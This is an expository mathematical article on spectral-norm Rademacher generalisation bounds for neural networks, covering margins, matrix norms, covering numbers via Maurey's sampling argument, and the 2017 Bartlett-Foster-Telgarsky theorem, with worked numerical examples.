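# Spectral-norm Rademacher generalisation bounds for neural networks

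## Background: margins, matrix norms and what the 2017 bound says

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of k classes. Its training error is the fraction of the n training examples that it gets wrong, and its test error is the probability that it gets a new example from the same source wrong. The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. Nobody can observe the test error directly, but adding an upper limit on the gap to the training error gives an upper limit on the test error.

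Spectral-norm bounds are generalisation bounds for neural networks. They limit the generalisation gap using the sizes of the network's weight matrices rather than the number of weights. Size here is measured mainly by the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved the best-known of these bounds in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017). Their proof, like others of its kind, averages some quantities over the training data and assumes the worst case for others. Whether a bound is tight or useless depends largely on which quantities are averaged.

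### Why counting labellings fails

Classical learning theory explains a small generalisation gap by how simple the function class is. The class is the set of functions that training could return, such as all networks of one architecture. If the class cannot fit most data sets but training finds a function in it that fits this one, the fit is evidence of a real pattern.

The oldest way to make "poor" precise is to count. With two classes there are $2^n$ ways to label n inputs, and a simple class achieves only some of them. Write $N_S$ for the number it achieves on the sample S. Telgarsky (2021), in *Deep learning theory lecture notes*, derives the resulting guarantee: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class has a generalisation gap of at most

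$$\frac{2}{n}\sqrt{2n\ln N_S}\;+\;3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $N_S$ grows like a power of $n$, both terms shrink to zero as $n$ grows. Bounds based on the VC dimension work by showing that $N_S$ grows this slowly. But if the class achieves all $2^n$ labellings, the first term equals $2\sqrt{2\ln 2}\approx 2.35$, however large $n$ is. An error rate never exceeds 1, so the bound is vacuous.

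Neural networks appear to be in the second position. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Ordinary networks trained with the same settings as before fit the random labels perfectly. As the share of corrupted labels rose from 0 to 1, the training error stayed at zero while the test error climbed to 90%, the error rate of guessing among ten classes. The same architectures generalise well when trained on the true labels.

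*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label results imply that the class is not simple. Random labels force a high test error because there is nothing to learn. If the class were simple, the gap between training and test error would have been small, so the training error would have been high too, but it was not. In most cases the networks still fit random labels very well with regularisation (penalties and other devices that discourage complicated solutions) switched on, so it is hard to rescue the classical account by arguing that regularisation shrinks the class in practice.

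The experiment shows that networks fit the particular random labellings tested, not all possible labellings. But a random labelling is typical, and a class that achieves only one labelling in a thousand still has $\ln N_S = n\ln 2 - 6.9$, so the counting bound barely changes when $n$ is large.

Bartlett and colleagues call any analysis of this type "doomed", since it cannot distinguish the class of networks from the class of all functions. The network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels also belong to the same class, so a bound that depends only on the class is the same for both, though the first has a small gap and the second a gap near 90 percentage points. A better bound has to depend on something that differs between the two trained networks. The 2017 theorem uses two such quantities, the norms of the weights and the confidence of the predictions.

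### The network and three matrix norms

The theorem concerns networks of the form

$$F_{\mathcal A}(x)=\sigma_L\big(A_L\,\sigma_{L-1}(A_{L-1}\cdots\sigma_1(A_1x)\cdots)\big),$$

where L is the number of layers and $A_i$ is the weight matrix at layer i, with one row per output unit. The formula has no bias vectors. Each $\sigma_i$ is a nonlinearity that training leaves alone. It must send the zero vector to zero, and it must be $\rho_i$-Lipschitz, which means that it never increases the distance between two vectors by more than a factor $\rho_i$. The usual choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero and has $\rho_i=1$. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest entry of each group, also has $\rho_i=1$ provided the groups do not overlap.

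A layer's features are the vector it outputs for one example, and the features of layer 0 are the input. The last layer outputs a score for each of the k classes, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The rows of the matrix X are the n training inputs, and W is the largest layer width, counting the input as layer 0.

Three ways of measuring a matrix appear again and again. The spectral norm $\|A\|_\sigma$ is the largest stretch, which is also the largest singular value. The Frobenius norm $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The (2,1) norm, in the form that the theorem needs, is the sum over output units of the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights. Take

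$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The spectral norm of $A$ is the square root of the larger eigenvalue of $A^\top A=\begin{pmatrix}25&20\\20&25\end{pmatrix}$. The eigenvalues are 45 and 5, so $\|A\|_\sigma=\sqrt{45}\approx 6.71$. The vector $(1, 1)$ attains this norm, since $A$ maps it to $(3, 9)$ and $\sqrt{90}/\sqrt{2}=\sqrt{45}$. The Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{9+0+16+25}=\sqrt{50}\approx 7.07$. The (2,1) norm is the sum of the row lengths, $3+\sqrt{41}\approx 9.40$.

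| Norm | The matrix A above | Identity matrix with m rows |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 6.71 | 1 |
| Frobenius | 7.07 | √m |
| (2,1), summed over rows | 9.40 | m |

The norms always come in this order. For the 1,000 × 1,000 identity matrix, they are 1, about 32 and 1,000. A bound in terms of one norm can therefore be hundreds of times larger than a similar-looking bound in terms of another.

Two points of notation cause mistakes. The standard (2,1) norm adds up the lengths of columns, so the sum of row lengths is written $\|A^\top\|_{2,1}$, with a transpose. Without the transpose, the example would give 5 + 5 = 10 instead of 9.40. Bartlett and colleagues write $\|\cdot\|_2$ for the Frobenius norm, while many other texts reserve that symbol for the spectral norm. Their $\|X\|_2$ is therefore $\|X\|_F=\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}$, and dividing it by $\sqrt n$ gives the root-mean-square length of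 the inputs.

### Margins and the ramp loss

The margin of a network on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If the scores are 2, 5 and 1.5, the margin is 3 when the second class is correct and −3 when the first is. A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a large positive margin means a small change in the scores would not overturn it.

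Margins had already resolved a similar puzzle in boosting, a method that builds a classifier by adding one weak rule per step. The class of possible classifiers grows with every step, yet the generalisation gap stays stable. Margin bounds stay flat or fall over the same steps.

Margins, however, are informative only relative to the size of the network that produced them, and the theorem provides a measure of that size. Multiplying the last weight matrix of a ReLU network by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. Bartlett and colleagues also found that the raw margins of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 look similar whether the labels are true or random.

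To use margins in a proof one needs a loss that changes gradually. The plain error count jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin crosses zero, so an arbitrarily small change in the weights can alter it. The ramp loss replaces the jump with a slope. For a margin m and a chosen threshold $\gamma>0$,

$$\ell_\gamma(m)=\begin{cases}1 & m\le 0,\\ 1-m/\gamma & 0\le m\le\gamma,\\ 0 & m\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

With $\gamma=4$, the example with margin 3 has a loss of 0.25, although the prediction is right. The ramp loss is never below the error count, so a bound on its average over new data also bounds the test error. It is never above the count of examples with margin $\gamma$ or less, which is easy to compute for a trained network. Its slope is at most $1/\gamma$, and the margin changes by at most twice the distance that the score vector moves, so the loss is $2/\gamma$-Lipschitz in the scores. As in every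 margin bound, there is a trade-off in choosing $\gamma$, because a larger value flattens the ramp, which helps the proof, but also counts more training examples as failures.

### Rademacher complexity and covering numbers

Rademacher complexity replaces the count of labellings with a measure that responds to scale. Draw n random signs $s_1,\dots,s_n$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a class H of real-valued functions and a sample S of n examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$, define

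$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(H)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_s\,\sup_{h\in H}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(z_i).$$

Rademacher complexity measures how well the best function in the class can match pure noise on this sample, averaged over the noise. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its matches and mismatches cancel on average. The class of all functions with values between −1 and 1 has complexity 1 on a sample of distinct points. Halving every function in a class halves its complexity but doesn't change the number of labellings the class can produce.

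A standard theorem turns this into a guarantee. Let $F_\gamma$ be the class that results from applying the ramp loss to the margins of every network in a class F. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network f in F satisfies

$$\Pr[f\text{ errs on a new example}]\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma(f)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(F_\gamma)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\widehat R_\gamma(f)$ is the average ramp loss on the training set. (The 2017 paper prints $\ln(1/\delta)$ when it states this lemma, but its own proof has $\ln(2/\delta)$.) The last term is the price of confidence, and it is modest: for n = 50,000 and $\delta=0.01$ it comes to 0.022. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the middle term.

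The definition uses the actual training inputs, so a typical sample can give a smaller value than the worst possible one. But the supremum runs over the entire class, including functions that no training run would produce. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *On the Rademacher Complexity of Linear Hypothesis Sets*, recall a converse for symmetric classes with values between −1 and 1: the expected size of the largest gap in the class is at least half the average Rademacher complexity, less a term of order $1/\sqrt n$. So Rademacher complexity is about right as a measure of the largest gap in a class, but this result does not show whether the trained network's gap is close to the largest in its class.

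The supremum is hard to evaluate directly for networks, and the 2017 proof uses covering numbers instead. The covering number of a set at scale ε is the smallest number of points in the set such that every member lies within distance ε of at least one of them. The interval from 0 to 1 has covering number 5 at scale 0.1, since points at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 suffice and four points do not. The unit cube in p dimensions needs $5^p$ points at the same scale if distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, so the logarithm of the covering number is proportional to p.

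Covers matter because a finite set of N vectors has a Rademacher complexity that grows only with $\sqrt{\ln N}$. Let U be the set of output vectors $(h(z_1),\dots,h(z_n))$ that the class can produce on the sample, and let $\mathcal N(U,\varepsilon)$ be its covering number in Euclidean distance. Replace each member of U by its nearest cover point, and the result is

$$\mathrm{Rad}_S(H)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\sup_{u\in U}\|u\|}{n}\sqrt{2\ln\mathcal N(U,\varepsilon)}.$$

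The form of the bound depends on what the proof covers. If it covers the weights, the size of the cover grows with the dimension of weight space, as with the cube, and the number of parameters returns as a factor. Bartlett and colleagues instead cover the network's outputs on the training sample, one layer at a time, using a lemma about a single matrix.

### The linear case in full

All of this is much simpler for linear functions, where the calculation takes four lines and needs no cover. Let H be the class of functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ whose weight vector has length at most a. Then

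$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{Rad}_S(H)&=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_s\sup_{\|w\|\le a}\Big\langle w,\sum_i s_ix_i\Big\rangle\\
&=\frac an\,\mathbb E_s\Big\|\sum_i s_ix_i\Big\|\\
&\le\frac an\sqrt{\mathbb E_s\Big\|\sum_i s_ix_i\Big\|^2}\\
&=\frac an\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}=\frac{a\|X\|_F}{n}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line moves the sum inside the inner product. In the second, the best $w$ points along the random vector $\sum_i s_ix_i$ and has the maximum length $a$. The third uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the mean of a quantity is at most the root of its mean square. The fourth expands the square. The cross terms $s_is_j\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$ average to zero because the signs are independent, leaving only the squared lengths of the $x_i$.

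The result is $a/\sqrt n$ times the root-mean-square input norm, $\|X\|_F/\sqrt n$, and does not depend explicitly on the input dimension. By contrast, counting labellings gives linear classifiers a complexity that grows with the square root of the dimension, whatever the lengths of $w$ and the inputs.

For linear functions, given $a$ and $n$, the root-mean-square norm of the inputs determines the Rademacher complexity to within a factor of $\sqrt2$. Jensen's inequality is the only lossy step in deriving the upper bound, and Awasthi and colleagues show that the complexity is never below $a\|X\|_F/(\sqrt2\,n)$. Two examples with $n=2$ show that both bounds can be attained. If the inputs are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the signed sum has length 5 whatever the signs, which equals $\|X\|_F$, so the upper bound is exact. If both inputs are (1, 0), the signed sum has length 2 half the time and 0 otherwise,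 so its mean length is 1. Since $\|X\|_F=\sqrt2$, the lower bound is exact in this case.

Many textbook statements nevertheless contain the maximum norm. *Generalization* (2024), a chapter of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, follows the derivation above as far as $\frac1n\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}$, then bounds each squared length by $R^2$, where $R=\max_i\|x_i\|$. The sum is then at most $nR^2$, and the complexity is at most $aR/\sqrt n$. Telgarsky takes the same step in an example on logistic regression, where all inputs have length at most 1 and $\sqrt n$ replaces $\|X\|_F$, and notes in a remark headed "Average case vs worst case" that $\sqrt n$ is looser.

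The only benefit of replacing the root-mean-square input norm with the maximum is a simpler formula. This leaves the bound unchanged if all inputs have the same length, but can make it much larger if their lengths vary. Suppose that 9,999 inputs have length 1 and one has length 100. The root-mean-square norm is then 1.41 and the maximum is 100, so the replacement makes the bound 71 times larger. For $n$ inputs, the bound can grow by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

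For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the margin of a linear predictor is the label times the output. The ramp loss contributes its slope $1/\gamma$, and the guarantee becomes

$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\big(\text{fraction of training margins}\le\gamma\big)+\frac{2a\|X\|_F}{\gamma n}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With a = 1, a root-mean-square input norm of 1, $\gamma=0.1$ and n = 50,000, the middle term is 0.089. Adding the confidence term of 0.022 bounds the test error at about 11 percentage points above the fraction of training examples with margins of 0.1 or less, which is a loose but meaningful guarantee.

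### The theorem

The neural network bound has the same shape. In place of the weight length a stands the spectral complexity of the network, $R_{\mathcal A}$. To write it out, first measure how far each layer lies from a fixed matrix $M_i$, relative to the layer's own spectral norm:

$$r_i=\frac{\|A_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}}{\|A_i\|_\sigma}.$$

The spectral complexity is then

$$R_{\mathcal A}=\big(\rho_1\|A_1\|_\sigma\big)\cdots\big(\rho_L\|A_L\|_\sigma\big)\cdot\Big(r_1^{2/3}+\cdots+r_L^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

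The $M_i$ are reference matrices, which one must choose before seeing the data. Theorem 1.1 of Bartlett and colleagues is as follows. Let the training examples and the new example be independent draws from any one distribution. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training set, every network $F_{\mathcal A}$ of the form above and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\Pr\Big[\arg\max_jF_{\mathcal A}(x)_j\neq y\Big]\;\le\;\widehat R_\gamma(F_{\mathcal A})+\widetilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_F\,R_{\mathcal A}}{\gamma n}\ln W+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

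Here $\widehat R_\gamma(F_{\mathcal A})$ is at most the fraction of training examples with margin $\gamma$ or less, and $\widetilde O$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all networks and all margins at once, so $\gamma$ can be chosen after training to make the bound as small as possible. The number of classes $k$ does not appear explicitly, whereas earlier multiclass bounds typically had a factor of $\sqrt k$.

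Dividing by the margin $\gamma$ makes the bound smaller for a network that classifies its training data decisively. The input norm $\|X\|_F$ accounts for the scale of the data, averaged over examples, as it does for linear functions. The spectral product $\prod_i\rho_i\|A_i\|_\sigma$ is an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest ratio of output change to input change. The (2,1) correction grows as a layer spreads its weight over many output units, relative to the largest factor by which the layer can stretch any vector. The reference matrices make the correction depend on how far each layer has moved from a known starting point, so a layer that has barely moved adds little.

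Suppose a two-layer ReLU network has the matrix A from the table in both layers, and both reference matrices are zero. The product of the spectral norms is 6.71 × 6.71 = 45. Each layer's ratio of (2,1) norm to spectral norm is 9.40/6.71 = 1.40. When all L ratios are equal, the correction is $L^{3/2}$ times the common ratio, here 2.83 × 1.40 = 3.96. The spectral complexity $R_{\mathcal A}$ is therefore about 178. Doubling the last matrix doubles both $R_{\mathcal A}$ and all the margins, so the bound at twice the old $\gamma$ is the same as before. Dividing the margins by $R_{\mathcal A}$ therefore removes the effect of this rescaling.

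The choice of reference matrix can matter more than anything else in the formula. Suppose all L layers are identity matrices of width m. If the reference matrices are zero, each ratio is m and the correction is $L^{3/2}m$. The correction drops to zero if the references are also identity matrices, because each layer then equals its reference. Bartlett and colleagues therefore suggest the identity as the reference for ResNets, in which each layer adds a modification to its own input, and zero for AlexNet, an older image classifier without that structure.

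The same example shows that the bound still depends on depth and width through the matrix norms. Bartlett and colleagues advertise a bound with no dependence on the number of layers or units outside logarithms, and people often repeat this claim, but it holds only for explicit dependence in the formula. A matrix's (2,1) norm is never smaller than its spectral norm, so with zero references the correction is at least $L^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for ten layers. It can be as large as $L^{3/2}W$, by a comparison in Telgarsky's notes. Where it falls in this range depends on the trained weights.

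The spectral product is the part of the theorem that remains worst-case. It multiplies the largest stretch of every layer, as if the features leaving one layer always pointed in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has spectral norm 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together never stretch anything by more than 10. With more layers, this gap can compound. The proof does not account for it because it bounds the layers without considering how neighbouring ones fit together. In 2017 Bartlett and colleagues listed as an open problem whether an average measured on the data could replace the worst-case Lipschitz constant of the nonlinearities. Telgarsky wished for the same thing in 2021, pointing out that ReLUs seem to output zero for many inputs,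 but added that it was "not clear how to do this".

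## Covering one layer: where the average feature norm enters

The root-mean-square norm of the inputs enters the 2017 theorem through a lemma about a single weight matrix. The lemma bounds the covering number of the set of outputs that a layer can produce on n fixed inputs as its weights vary.

Let X be the n × d matrix with one example per row, and let A be a d × m matrix of weights. The product XA has one row per example and one column per output unit. Column j of A holds the incoming weights of output unit j, so A is the transpose of the network's weight matrix $A_i$, and $\|A\|_{2,1}$ is the theorem's $\|A_i^\top\|_{2,1}$. In the case that the theorem needs, Lemma 3.2 of Bartlett and colleagues is

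$$\ln\mathcal N\big(\{XA:\|A\|_{2,1}\le a\},\,\varepsilon\big)\;\le\;\left\lceil\frac{a^2\|X\|_F^2}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2dm).$$

The Frobenius norm measures distance between outputs, so covering at scale $\varepsilon$ allows a root-mean-square error of up to $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ per example. The dimensions $d$ and $m$ appear only inside the logarithm.

### Maurey's sampling argument

The proof approximates a weighted average of many vectors by a plain average of a few of them. Suppose U is a weighted average of vectors in D dimensions, each of length at most 1. By Carathéodory's theorem, D + 1 of the vectors are enough to write U exactly as a weighted average. Far fewer are enough to approximate U, and their number does not depend on D. For any k, some k of the vectors, with repetitions allowed, have a plain average within $1/\sqrt k$ of U.

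Bernard Maurey found this result but did not publish it. Pisier (1981) presented it in a seminar paper, *Remarques sur un résultat non publié de B. Maurey*. Zhang (2002) used it to cover linear predictors in *Covering Number Bounds of Certain Regularized Linear Function Classes*. Bartlett and colleagues extended Zhang's method from weight vectors to matrices.

The version for covering allows the weights to have any total. Let $U=\sum_i\alpha_iV_i$ with nonnegative weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to β > 0, and let every $V_i$ have length at most 1. Draw k independent random vectors $W_1,\dots,W_k$, each equal to $\beta V_i$ with probability $\alpha_i/\beta$. Every draw has mean U. The average $\overline W$ of the draws therefore satisfies

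$$\mathbb E\|U-\overline W\|^2=\frac1{k^2}\sum_{l=1}^k\mathbb E\|U-W_l\|^2=\frac{\mathbb E\|W_1\|^2-\|U\|^2}{k}\le\frac{\beta^2}{k}.$$

The cross terms vanish because the draws are independent and have mean U, just as the random signs cancelled in the linear case. A random quantity cannot always exceed its mean, so at least one sequence of k draws has a squared error of at most $\beta^2/k$. The proof requires only that such a sequence exists.

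The rate $1/\sqrt k$ cannot improve unless the bound depends on the dimension. If U is the plain average of N perpendicular unit vectors, any weighted average of only k of them lies at least $\sqrt{1/k-1/N}$ from U, which is close to $1/\sqrt k$ when N is large. *Optimality of no-dimensional bounds in Banach spaces* (2026) proves that the power of k is also optimal in a wider family of spaces, even when the k vectors can have unequal weights.

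### The proof of the lemma

Maurey's argument requires writing XA as a combination of matrices from a fixed list, with a known bound on the total weight.

Let $c_i$ be the length of column i of X, which holds the values of one feature across all n examples. We divide each column by its length to get a matrix Y with unit columns, leaving out any column that is entirely zero. To compensate, we multiply row i of A by $c_i$ and call the result B. Then XA = YB.

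**Write the product as a combination.** Let $E_{ij}$ be the d × m matrix with a 1 in row i and column j and zeros elsewhere. Then

$$XA=\sum_{i=1}^d\sum_{j=1}^m B_{ij}\,(YE_{ij}).$$

The matrix $YE_{ij}$ has column i of Y as its column j and zeros everywhere else, so its Frobenius norm is 1. The list includes both $YE_{ij}$ and $-YE_{ij}$ so that all the weights can be nonnegative. It has 2dm matrices, and XA is a combination of them with weights $|B_{ij}|$.

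**Limit the total weight.** Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to each output unit separately:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_i c_i|A_{ij}|\;\le\;\sum_j\Big(\sum_i c_i^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\sum_iA_{ij}^2\Big)^{1/2}=\|X\|_F\,\|A\|_{2,1}\;\le\;a\|X\|_F.$$

The average over examples enters in this line, and no step of the proof uses the length of the longest example. The sum $\sum_ic_i^2$ adds up the squared entries of X column by column. Adding the same entries row by row gives the sum of the squared lengths of the examples, which is n times their mean squared length.

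Let $\bar a=a\|X\|_F$. The total weight may fall short of $\bar a$, but the covering argument requires the same total for every A. *ECE543 Project Paper* (Yang, 2019), a step-by-step account of the 2017 proof, explains how to make up the difference by adding equal weight to some matrix on the list and to its negative until the total reaches $\bar a$. The two additions cancel, so XA does not change.

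By Maurey's argument, we can choose k matrices from the list whose average, multiplied by $\bar a$, is within $\bar a/\sqrt k$ of XA. This distance is at most ε if $k=\lceil a^2\|X\|_F^2/\varepsilon^2\rceil$. There are $(2dm)^k$ sequences of k matrices from the list, and the logarithm of this number is the right-hand side of the lemma.

In a small example, the inputs are (3, 1) and (4, 0), and one output unit has weights 0.6 and −0.8, so its outputs are 1 and 2.4. The columns of X have lengths 5 and 1, so the rescaled weights are 3 and −0.8, and their absolute values sum to 3.8. The weight vector has length 1, so we can take a = 1, which limits this sum to $\bar a=\sqrt{26}\approx5.10$. For k = 4, one possible choice is the first unit column, (0.6, 0.8), three times and the negative of the second, (−1, 0), once. Multiplying their average by 5.10 gives (1.02, 3.06), which is 0.66 away from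 the true outputs and within the guaranteed bound of 2.55.

Bartlett and colleagues require the points of a cover to lie inside the set that they cover, and they rely on this when they stack layers. In this case, however, the sampled point corresponds to weights of about 0.76 and −1.27, whose length is 1.49, above the permitted limit of 1. Replacing each such point with the nearest point of the set $\{XA:\|A\|_{2,1}\le a\}$ fixes this. Since the set is convex, the replacement is never further from any member of the set than the original point was, so the cover keeps its size and scale.

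The lemma still assumes the worst case for the weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz step is exact only if the absolute weights entering each output unit are proportional to the column lengths $c_i$. A layer that puts its largest weights on features with small values has a much smaller total, but the lemma's bound does not account for this.

Rescaling is also optional. Yang notes that without it the same argument gives $\max_ic_i^2\,\|A\|_1^2/\varepsilon^2$ in place of $\|X\|_F^2\|A\|_{2,1}^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\|A\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of A. Both expressions come from upper bounds on the same sum, $\sum_{ij}c_i|A_{ij}|$, and neither is always smaller. If all the columns of X have equal length, the expression without rescaling is never larger, and it is smaller when the weights are sparse. If one column is much longer than the rest, rescaling can give a much smaller bound.

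Leaving out the rescaling also makes the list of weight matrices independent of the data. *Bridging the Gap* (2024), on robust generalisation, builds its cover this way, so one fixed list works for every X with norm at most b.

### How large the cover is

Consider a layer with d = m = 100 and a = 10, and let n = 10,000 examples have a root-mean-square norm of 1, so that $\|X\|_F=100$. Choose ε = 50, which allows a root-mean-square error of 0.5 per example. Since the spectral norm of A is at most 10, the outputs have a root-mean-square length of at most 10. The lemma needs

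$$k=\frac{10^2\times100^2}{50^2}=400$$

draws from a list of 20,000 matrices. The log covering number is at most 400 × ln 20,000, or about 3,960.

The older approach covers every weight separately. The layer has 10,000 weights, each between −10 and 10. An error of 0.005 in every weight changes A by at most 0.5 in Frobenius norm and XA by at most 50, so 2,000 grid points per weight are enough. The log covering number is 10,000 × ln 2,000, or about 76,000, which is 19 times larger. A better cover treats the matrix as a point in a 10,000-dimensional ball and reduces the figure to about 37,000.

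Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, distinguish parameter-counting bounds, which have the norms inside the logarithm and the dimensions outside, from norm-based bounds, which have the reverse. If the number of output units doubles and *a* stays fixed, the lemma's figure rises by 7%, to about 4,240, while the grid's figure more than doubles.

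The advantage depends on the scale: the lemma's bound grows like $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the grid's only like $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. Part of the lemma's growth arises because $(2dm)^k$ counts every order of the draws separately, although the order does not affect their average. *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), which proves similar lemmas for convolutional layers, counts draws that differ only in order once, which gives $\binom{N+k-1}{k}$ for a list of $N$ items. For the example layer, the log covering numbers are as follows.

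| ε | Error per example (root mean square) | k | Lemma 3.2 | Counting without order | Grid over weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 990 | 627 | 69,100 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 400 | 3,960 | 1,965 | 76,000 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99,000 | 19,100 | 92,100 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 40,000 | 396,000 | 38,200 | 99,000 |

At a permitted error of 0.1 per example, the lemma as stated already gives a worse bound than the grid. The more careful count gives a better bound than the grid until the permitted error falls to between 0.005 and 0.01.

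A more precise version of Maurey's argument helps much less. *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement* (Tinarrage, 2026) gives the best possible constant for each dimension D. When k is at most about half of D, the error $1/\sqrt k$ is multiplied by $\sqrt{(D+1-k)/D}$. Here D is at most dm = 10,000, so 385 draws suffice instead of 400.

The norm-based cover is smaller than the grid only when the norms are small. Setting a = 10 for 100 output units means that the units' incoming weight vectors have an average length of only 0.1. If each had length 1, a would be 100. The figures in the table depend on a and ε only through their ratio, so at ε = 50 a layer with a = 100 would have the figures in the last row, where the lemma's value is four times the grid's.

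### Root mean square against maximum

The lemma depends on the data only through $\|X\|_F^2$, the sum of the squared lengths of the examples, so neither the directions of the examples nor how the total is divided among them matters.

Replacing the root-mean-square norm with the maximum norm multiplies the log covering number by the square of their ratio, whereas for linear functions it multiplied the bound by the ratio itself. Suppose that 990 examples have length 1 and 10 have length 30. The squared lengths sum to 990 + 9,000 = 9,990, so the root-mean-square norm is $\sqrt{9.99}\approx3.16$, while the maximum is 30. For the 100 × 100 layer with a = 10 and an error of 0.5 per example, the lemma gives k = 3,996. Replacing every length with the maximum would give k = 360,000. The maximum is about 9.5 times the root mean square, so the log covering number grows about 90-fold.

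The limit of √n on this ratio, stated earlier without proof, follows from two inequalities. Let R be the greatest length among the n examples, and suppose that R > 0. The sum of squared lengths includes $R^2$, and none of its n terms exceeds $R^2$, so

$$R^2\le\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i\|^2\le nR^2,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 1\le\frac{R}{\|X\|_F/\sqrt n}\le\sqrt n.$$

The ratio reaches $\sqrt n$ when all the examples but one are zero. It equals 1 at the first layer if every input is scaled to unit length before training. Normalisation inside a network can also lower the ratio, though not always to 1. In the transformers that Trauger and Tewari analyse, a normalisation step projects each row of features onto the unit ball, which shortens rows longer than 1 and leaves shorter ones unchanged. All rows therefore end up with length 1 only if none was shorter than that before the projection.

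Some later covering bounds use the maximum feature norm again because they give a stronger guarantee. Trauger and Tewari restate a lemma by Edelman and colleagues (2022) in which the cover must be within η of the true output on every example, not just on average. Up to logarithmic factors, its log covering number is $a^2R^2/\eta^2$, where a again bounds a (2,1) norm and R bounds the length of every example. In the same units, with $\eta=\varepsilon/\sqrt n$, Lemma 3.2 gives $a^2/\eta^2$ times the mean squared length. The maximum appears in the first bound because the cover must be fine enough for the longest example, however rare such examples are, whereas a cover that must be accurate only on average can have larger errors on a few examples.

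Trauger and Tewari build covers that work for every input within a norm limit, whether or not it appears in the sample. The size of these covers does not grow with the number of examples, which for a transformer also removes the length of the input sequence from the bound. For ordinary classification, the average version has a practical advantage because it uses the norm of the sample actually drawn, so it applies to inputs from a normal distribution, whose norms have no upper limit.

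At the first layer, X is the data, so its norm is known. At a deeper layer, X consists of the features that the earlier layers produce, so its norm also depends on those layers' weights.

### Why the (2,1) norm

Lemma 3.2 in full covers a family of norms. Let p and q be conjugate exponents, meaning that 1/p + 1/q = 1, let r and s be another such pair, and let p be at most 2. If $\|A\|_{q,s}\le a$ and the entrywise p-norm of X is at most b, the log covering number is at most

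$$\left\lceil\frac{a^2b^2m^{2/r}}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil\ln(2dm).$$

The theorem uses p = q = 2 and s = 1, so r is infinite and the factor $m^{2/r}$ is 1. Using the Frobenius norm of A instead means setting s = r = 2, so the factor becomes m, the number of output units.

Covering the output units one at a time shows where this factor comes from. Let $a_j$ be the length of the incoming weights of unit j. Give this unit a share $t_j$ of the permitted squared error $\varepsilon^2$, with the shares adding up to 1. Apart from rounding and logarithms, the log covering number for unit j is $a_j^2\|X\|_F^2/(t_j\varepsilon^2)$, and the layer's total is

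$$\frac{\|X\|_F^2}{\varepsilon^2}\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{a_j^2}{t_j}.$$

With equal shares, $t_j=1/m$, the sum is $m\sum_ja_j^2=m\|A\|_F^2$. The best shares are proportional to $a_j$, and they reduce the sum to $(\sum_ja_j)^2=\|A\|_{2,1}^2$. The (2,1) norm thus comes from allowing more error where the weights are large. Covering the whole matrix at once gives the same norm without fixing the lengths $a_j$ in advance, but with a slightly larger logarithmic factor, ln(2dm) instead of ln(2d).

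A Frobenius-norm cover unavoidably needs some extra dimension factor. Bartlett and colleagues point out that one appears even when X is the identity matrix, and comparing volumes confirms it. Let d = m = 100 and ε = a/2. The matrices with Frobenius norm at most a form a ball in 10,000 dimensions, and its volume is $2^{10{,}000}$ times that of a ball with half the radius. Any cover therefore has a log size of at least 10,000 × ln 2, or about 6,930. Without the factor m, the formula in Lemma 3.2 would give $4\times100\times\ln20{,}000\approx3{,}960$, which is below this minimum. With the factor, it gives about 396,000, so the factor needed for this layer may be well below m.

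The (2,1) version of the lemma is never worse than the Frobenius version, because $\|A\|_{2,1}\le\sqrt m\,\|A\|_F$. Its bound on the log covering number is smaller by a factor of m when only one output unit has nonzero incoming weights, and the two versions agree when all units' incoming weight vectors have the same Euclidean norm. The first preprint of the 2017 paper used a larger quantity, the sum of the absolute entries, which can exceed the (2,1) norm by a factor of up to the square root of the number of inputs to each unit.

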